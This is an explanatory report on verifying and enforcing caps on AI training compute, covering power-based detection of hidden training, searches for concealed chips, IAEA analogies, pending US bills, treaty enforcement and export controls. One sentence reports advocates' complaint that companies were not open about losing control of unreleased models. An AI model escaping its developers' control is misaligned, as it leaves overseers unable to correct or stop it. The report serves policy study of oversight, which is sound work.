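Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly whenever the program updates the weights. The researchers then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by between 28%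 and 69%. They tested each disguise on software that had been given examples of only the other three. The software caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software to recognise permitted work and flag everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the method depends on complete, untampered recordings of the permitted work. An incomplete set causes constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but if the operator has corrupted the recordings, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

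Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. At his false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An agency would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered them together, which is reasonable because a large training run uses many chips at once.

Other work-in-progress methods measure quantities instead of recognising patterns. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses a record of power use to derive an upper limit on hidden computation of any kind, which suits a cap set in FLOP. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to commit to a record of all data entering and leaving a cluster, giving inspectors raw evidence to check later. It does not cover undeclared chips.

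An agency could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But the restriction will become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

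Mechanisms inside the chips could eventually replace much of this. An H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults and did not protect them from a dishonest owner. Researchers have proposed adding a second processor in a sealed case, which would meter the chip, sign a record of the chip's work and erase its keys if anyone broke in. Ansari found no working prototype. Current Nvidia chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, but according to Ansari this does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, such as large training runs.

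### Looking for hidden chips

All these checks apply only to chips the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding other chips is the first part of verification to fail as a cap is lowered.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. If the owner concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that their figure of 10,000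 chips for reliable detection comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

How much this matters depends on the cap. If chips run at 40% of their rated speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days, but would take eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellites and electricity records might therefore be enough to enforce Aguirre's cap, at least against a single hidden site, but could not enforce MIRI's.

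No inspector can prove that a country has no hidden chips, so the agency has to search in enough independent ways that at least one would probably reveal a large secret site. People may be the best source, because a hidden site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. If every new chip were registered immediately, the agency would only have to search for chips made before the treaty, and those would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

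### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, some of which have versions at different stages of readiness. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms that matter most to an inspector.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | The number and type of declared chips | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
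| Power monitoring | Whether a large site is busy | Usable now for rough checks |
| Recognising the type of work | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with honest operators; near-term with dishonest ones |
| Timed signals | A chip's rough location | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Re-running declared training | Whether a training log is true | Needs research |
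| Tamper-resistant meters and signed records | What a chip computed | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | That several governments agreed to a run | Speculative |

A treaty most needs the methods near the bottom of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. If work began in 2027, they would be common between 2033 and 2035, or later. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them, a change Ansari estimates could happen between about 2032 and 2036.

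Scher and Thiergart also find that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they remain fairly hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors can live at a data centre, for example, they have less need for a chip that reports its own location. They estimate that one version of the sealed second processor could probably go from design to testing in under two years, and engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

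*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses several kinds of agreement. It finds that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The study's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency and that armies use AI for secret work.

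The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the experts consulted disagreed about verification hardware for use between states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic called it a "total impossibility". The board suggests starting with developers' own reports and audit trails that are hard to falsify, while work on the hardware continues.

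All three studies consider computing power one of the most promising things to verify, and none claims that a government can currently check a rival's secret data centre without going inside. They differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to grant.

### Showing enough without giving away secrets

As with weapons, even a government that keeps to the treaty has secrets to protect from inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the army. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show a rival how quickly the country could start a large AI project, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models.

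Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. If analysts can infer more from the same data, the inspected government will release less of it. The other side then doubts compliance more and asks for more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying.

Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre to get round this. Both governments would examine the building, the computers and the software before use. The inspected country would then send in its secret records, the computers would compare them with the declaration, and only the result would leave the data centre. The centre would also provide the trusted computer needed for re-running training. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the chips or the software. The UN board notes that ordinary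 confidential-computing features are unlikely to withstand every state's attacks.

Some checks reveal little secret information. Timed signals give only a rough location, and a probe on a power cable does not read the model's code. An agency could use these checks for routine monitoring and ask for secret records only when it found a discrepancy.

### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of its tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The main ones compare as follows:

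| Nuclear safeguard | Equivalent for computing | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised list of the material at a site | List of chips, servers and network equipment | Chips have serial numbers, so a count can be exact |
| Balance of material received, used and shipped | Balance of chips received, moved and scrapped | A chip that never moves can still do forbidden work |
| Inspections and cameras | Inspections and cameras | A camera cannot record what a chip computes |
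| Swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium | Monitoring of power and heat | A finished training run leaves no residue |
| Controls on enrichment technology | Controls on chip-making machines | One company makes the machines for the finest circuits |
| Database of news, research and trade reports | The same, for chips and models | Researchers could build it without any treaty |

Krawec rates the public database as the most feasible in the short term and mandatory inventories as much less so, because no agency has the power to demand them. Voluntary reporting by developers falls in between.

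Chips are easier to count than uranium, which changes form as factories process it and can stick to pipes. In most other respects, chips are harder to control. Border detectors can find uranium because it is radioactive, while a chip looks like other electronics. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year. Recovering stolen plutonium also takes it away from the thief, whereas any number of copies may remain after inspectors recover a stolen model.

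### How much checking is enough

In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans asked for seven.

Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a bomb. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven a 7% chance. Good intelligence would improve the odds, but scientists could not determine how great a risk of missing a test either government should accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed that year left underground tests legal.

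Verification is "adequate" when governments decide to accept the remaining doubt. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban could insist that any possible way to cheat made it unacceptable, while supporters could reply that cheating would be difficult and the consequences of being caught severe. Daley expects the same argument over computing power, about how large a secret training run the agency must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. A warning is of little use if it comes after somebody has trained and copied the model.

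Governments can prepare for this argument by testing the methods together before they negotiate. A group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for two decades of testing, so Daley recommends short rounds that researchers can begin unofficially.

### A declared site of 10,000 chips

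Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Its inventory lists 9,840 chips at the start of the year, 240 received, 64 returned for repair and 16 scrapped, which leaves 10,000.

Inspectors scan the serial numbers and find 9,992 chips. Eight are missing, the number in one standard server. They ask the manufacturer's repair centre, whose records list a server with the missing serial numbers. The company had forgotten to log it. If nobody could find the server, eight chips alone would be no great danger, since MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without supervision. But the same loss at a hundred sites would add up to 800 chips, so the agency would keep the case open and look for a pattern.

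Next they check what the chips did. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours between them. With chips at 40% of their rated speed, the table shows how many of those hours each limit represents:

| Training FLOP | Rule at this level | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI's monitoring begins | 7,000 | 0.1% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI's limit on further training of existing models | 69,000 | 1% |
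| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI's limit on training | 690,000 | 10% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre's limit on training | 690 million | The whole site for eight years |

To rule out an undeclared run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the company's records would have to be accurate to within one part in a thousand. Records missing 5% of the hours would still be enough to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that month, though the agency would also have to add up the gaps across months.

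The log does not show what one group of 1,000 chips was doing for 200 hours. That is 200,000 chip-hours, enough for 2.9×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The company says the cooling had failed and the chips were idle.

The inspectors ask for the repair bill and look at the electricity records. Assume a chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt when the chip is busy and 0.3 kilowatts when it is idle. The group would then have drawn 1 megawatt if busy and 0.3 megawatts if idle. Ordinary changes in demand could hide that difference at a site that draws about 10 megawatts, but a meter on the group's own supply would show it clearly. If the meter reads 0.3 megawatts and the bill is genuine, the inspectors can close the case.

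If the power meter reads 1 megawatt, the chips were working and the company's explanation was wrong. The company might then claim that the chips were answering customers' questions and that the logging software had failed. Inspectors could check this claim against the network records and the customers' bills, and use the jointly checked data centre to re-run a sample of the requests without reading them. They could also interview each of the engineers on duty separately.

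If the network records were missing too and the engineers' accounts conflicted, the agency could not establish whether the chips had served customers or trained a model. It could report only that 200,000 chip-hours remained unexplained, nearly three times the amount needed to reach MIRI's limit on further training. Its member governments would have to decide whether that was too much.

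## Enforcing limits at home and between states

An inspector who can show that a company broke a limit still needs someone with the power to punish or stop the company. Within a country, a regulator, court or prosecutor can do that. If a state breaks a limit, only other governments can act, and a state able to build dangerous AI may be strong enough to resist them.

### Licences, fines, court orders and prison

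Licensing gives a regulator the most control, because the developer has to wait for approval and the regulator does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. If a company breaks the conditions, the regulator can withdraw its licence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, would let national regulators withdraw licences and shut down training runs. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

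A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the profit from the violation. If a developer expects to make $500 million by releasing a model without approval and sees a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

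A court order can stop a company before it does harm, but somebody first has to persuade a judge. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a federal bill that relies on such orders. Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely gives the company some credit for proposing a test that courts can enforce, but notes that much depends on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". A model that could help somebody develop a pathogen over two years might eventually kill far more than 50 people, yet a judge might not consider the danger imminent.

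Hashim (2026) thinks Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic said it would revise the bill after AI safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

*A Narrow Path* would let regulators prosecute the individuals responsible for a violation, who could not pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually must show that the defendant knew what was happening. That would be hard if an engineer had miscounted and trained a model slightly past a limit, and easier if executives had hidden chips or falsified logs. Criminal law is therefore best kept for deliberate concealment.

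None of these measures does much about an open-weight model that is already public. A court can order the developer to stop distributing it, but people who have downloaded it will still have their copies.

### Three bills that would let the government block a model

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that in 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. The US government later turned against regulation, and a narrower consensus formed that companies should have to write and publish safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on such frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

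The bills before Congress in December 2026 go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do it:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
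| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limit on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can require one |

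All three could stop a company from releasing a model. MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would make this easiest, because the company could not release the model until it had permission. Under FRONTIER, the regulator would have no binding standard for judging a model, so a company would probably find it easier to challenge a decision to block its release.

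A model can also do harm before its release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act addresses this risk most directly, because it would have government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. A rule that applied only to releases would let a company use a dangerous model for its own research indefinitely.

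The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to a compute cap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

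The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt to a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has found they have since 2020, they would be about eleven times larger by then. The emergency power is also meant for extreme cases. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would impose civil penalties for other violations.

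Any of these laws would need enough people to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the strength of an earlier framework's requirement would depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It adds that, with only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, at least while there are so few companies to test.

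None of the three bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is the only one with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but to enact any of the bills they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

But lawmakers have quickly changed their minds about overriding state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set national standards and avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of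 the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

Another proposal, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A draft covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

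A California bill would go further than any of these by directly capping the computing power used to build more capable systems. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would let the governor's emergency services office set the pace of development. It would also require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. A company could not get round the cap by doing many small training runs, as it could with a limit on each run. But it would have a reason to label research as risk reduction or customer service, and the verifiers would have to judge whether the label was right.

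### Commitments without penalties

American companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

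More governments support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but it requires less. Six countries and ten companies signed it in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

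A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to check than a promise to test a model wherever appropriate, so the Accord is the more useful of the two, although neither sets a penalty. A government can still put pressure on a company that breaks a promise, for instance by refusing to buy its products. It can use the same pressure to make a company drop a safety condition, as the dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department showed.

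ARI and its allies told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, because companies decide how much to disclose. If a company can dismiss its auditor and ignore the auditor's advice, the auditor may find a dangerous model but cannot stop it.

### From diplomacy to sabotage

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition and expect nearly every other country to join. MIRI thinks a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless the two could enforce it worldwide.

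The coalition would respond to reluctant states and violators in stages:

1. It would offer benefits to countries that join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
2. It would deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that stay out.
3. It would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans against a country or group that was working towards superintelligence.
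4. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

These measures would put a lot of pressure on a small country that depends on imported chips, but much less on the United States or China. If one of those two broke the treaty, the other could impose sanctions, but its main threat would be to resume its own development. That threat may deter violations as long as both governments would rather avoid a race than try to win one.

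Economic sanctions are also slow, often taking years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all. MIRI would let countries keep their chips in monitored data centres, and accepts that a government that expelled the inspectors might be able to build superintelligence quickly. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, it could match the largest publicly known training run in about five months. MIRI estimates that decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but prefers to keep them so that people can go on using existing AI.

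Disruption could range from a cyberattack on a data centre to an air strike. States have done both to nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do. An attack on a data centre in either country could lead to nuclear war, particularly if the centre also served the military and its generals took the strike for the start of a wider attack.

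The attackers might also be wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. If the agency reported 200,000 unexplained chip-hours, the cause might be a secret training run or broken logging software. No sensible government would bomb a nuclear power over such ambiguous evidence, and a violator would know it. Governments could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by agreeing in advance what each kind of evidence justifies and how much time a suspected state gets to explain itself. But a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state is credible only if the country making it believes that letting the violation continue would be at least as bad as war.

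### Limiting a rival's access to chips

The United States already restricts other countries' computing power without a treaty. Its export controls kept many advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for these chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

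The rule could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That delay would matter in a race, but it would not cap what Moonshot can eventually build.

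The United States can enforce the rule without inspecting anything in China by threatening the companies that sell or host the chips. Those companies need to know who their real customers are. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of this, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to the company. Counting the chips would not have shown who was using them, since whoever holds them can rent them to a hidden customer.

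Export controls are also a poor substitute for an agreed limit, because the United States does not restrict its own laboratories in return. To Chinese officials, they look like an attempt to win the AI race. They give China another reason to build its own chip industry, and the more that industry produces, the harder it may be for a future coalition to enforce a treaty by withholding chips.

### What a treaty would face inside China

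*A Narrow Path* proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced in each country by a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". China's one-party system makes such independence close to impossible. Chinese regulators showed they could stop a company in 2020, when they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. But a regulator that answers to the party is much less able to stop a project the party wants.

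Local officials in China might also protect a laboratory that brings investment to their region. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed after the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty would probably need similar inspections, so that a local official could not delay a visit or rewrite a safety report.

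A company could get round the rules by training several models below the threshold, getting each one certified and then combining them into a stronger one. Internal review boards, which many Western regulators rely on, would offer little protection in Chinese companies where they lack independence and political support. Western boards are not always independent either, so international inspectors should check computing records and finished models wherever the company is based.

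China's civil nuclear industry offers a better model than an independent regulator. Two Chinese agencies supervise it under ministries led by the Communist Party, and the IAEA carries out inspections there. A treaty could similarly require technical competence, open records and international access without requiring China to change its political system. These requirements would help if the national leadership wanted to comply but local officials or companies did not.

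It would not help if a country's leaders themselves decided to leave the agreement or cheat. North Korea stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until it was close to having a bomb, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it wanted missile defences. China might likewise comply while it needed foreign chips and reconsider when it could make enough of its own. The United States already has less to lose from leaving, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips.

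### Whether rivals would comply

Many people reject compute caps because they expect rivals to cheat. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each government gains by developing powerful AI, whatever the others do.
2. Each can break an agreement without the others noticing.
3. Every government knows this, so none will sign.

The first premise depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a government races, 10% if both sides go slowly and 60% if only the rival races. If q is the probability that the rival goes slowly, a government that goes slowly faces a risk of (60 − 50q)%. A government that cared only about survival would therefore go slowly if it thought q was above 0.2, because its risk would then be below 50%.

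Governments also want power, and may accept extra risk for the advantage they could gain by racing. A government that would accept 15 percentage points of extra risk would hold back only if it put q above 0.5. One that would accept 40 points or more would race even if it was certain that its rival would not. The argument about defection therefore holds for governments that see little danger or value supremacy very highly, but not for those that are frightened enough.

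American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but MIRI judged that, by mid-2025, neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. People inside AI companies seem more worried. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company that would never slow down alone may welcome a rule that also binds its competitors, though signing a statement is much easier than obeying such a rule.

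The second premise is about right for autonomous weapons but too strong for large training runs. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s might escape detection, but with current methods it would need about four years to match the largest known training run. A site big enough to match that run in weeks would be hard to hide. So the violations that are easiest to hide bring the smallest gain, which makes a compute cap more stable than a ban on a drone's software setting. This advantage will shrink as developers learn to train strong models with less computation.

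The third step does not follow even if both premises are true, because governments do sign agreements they cannot fully verify. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Some may not have wanted the weapons anyway, and others may have valued the norm against them. But the Soviet Union joined and ran a secret weapons programme, so signing is weak evidence that a state will comply. A better version of the argument is that a treaty could restrain honest governments while a dishonest one pulled ahead.

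Better verification partly addresses the fear that a rival will cheat, because it gives a government more reason to believe the rival is complying and early warning if it stops. MIRI suggests starting with measures to build confidence and exchange information, which carry little risk if the other side cheats, and adding limits as trust and political support grow. The weakness of this approach is that somebody may train a dangerous model before the limits are in place.

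### Surveillance and concentrated power

To enforce a compute cap and MIRI's limits on research, governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres, check how customers use them and question researchers. Governments could misuse these powers to spy on companies or punish critics.

MIRI accepts that authoritarians could misuse parts of its plan, but argues that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control such a system. MIRI also proposes safeguards, including narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control shared between countries.

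That is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others are comparing new surveillance powers with ordinary commercial competition, and to them the surveillance looks worse. Some measures are also much more intrusive than others. A probe on the power cable of a large data centre reveals almost nothing about individuals. Interviews with thousands of researchers are far more intrusive, and checks on what people ask a chatbot would be worse still. A government can adopt the first without the others, but the lower it sets the cap on computing power, the further it has to extend its inspections.

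A treaty would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, only the United States and China would initially sit on the governing council, so they would decide how much computing an Indian university or a French company could use. MIRI wants few members so that the council can act quickly, and expects to admit others later. A country without a seat could reasonably worry that the two leaders would protect their own industries, as nuclear powers have often kept weapons they deny to others.

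### Lost benefits and the case for resilience

A long halt would also delay things people want, such as better medicines and cheaper expert advice. MIRI would keep existing models in use and allow narrow systems, so people would miss only further improvements. Those losses could still be large, because MIRI thinks the halt may have to last for decades. A five-year pause would mean smaller losses and let governments look at new evidence before extending it, but MIRI warns that it might not give researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe.

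Some critics would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how fast it affects the world. If they are right, institutions have time to adapt, and reforming them is a better use of effort than trying to stop the technology from advancing.

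Unlike a ban, resilience works even if nobody catches violators. A hospital that can run without its computers is safer from every hacker, including one using an AI model that no treaty covers. Companies that check orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to produce a pathogen, whether the customer got the design from a large chatbot or a small biology model. A country also benefits from these measures even if its rivals do nothing.

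MIRI answers that some attacks will always be cheaper than the defence against them, and gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can win eventually, attackers may be ahead for a while. An AI that finds flaws in software could be available years before engineers have repaired the computers that run a power grid. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

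Governments can build resilience and restrict AI at the same time, and resilience is more useful against small models, open-weight models and ordinary criminals. The choice is harder when the two conflict, for example when a cap on computing power would delay a model that could help engineers repair software. People who think superintelligence is unlikely, or would arrive slowly, should usually favour allowing the model, but those who think the next few models could be uncontrollable should favour the cap, because better hospitals and repaired software would probably not be enough to stop such a model.
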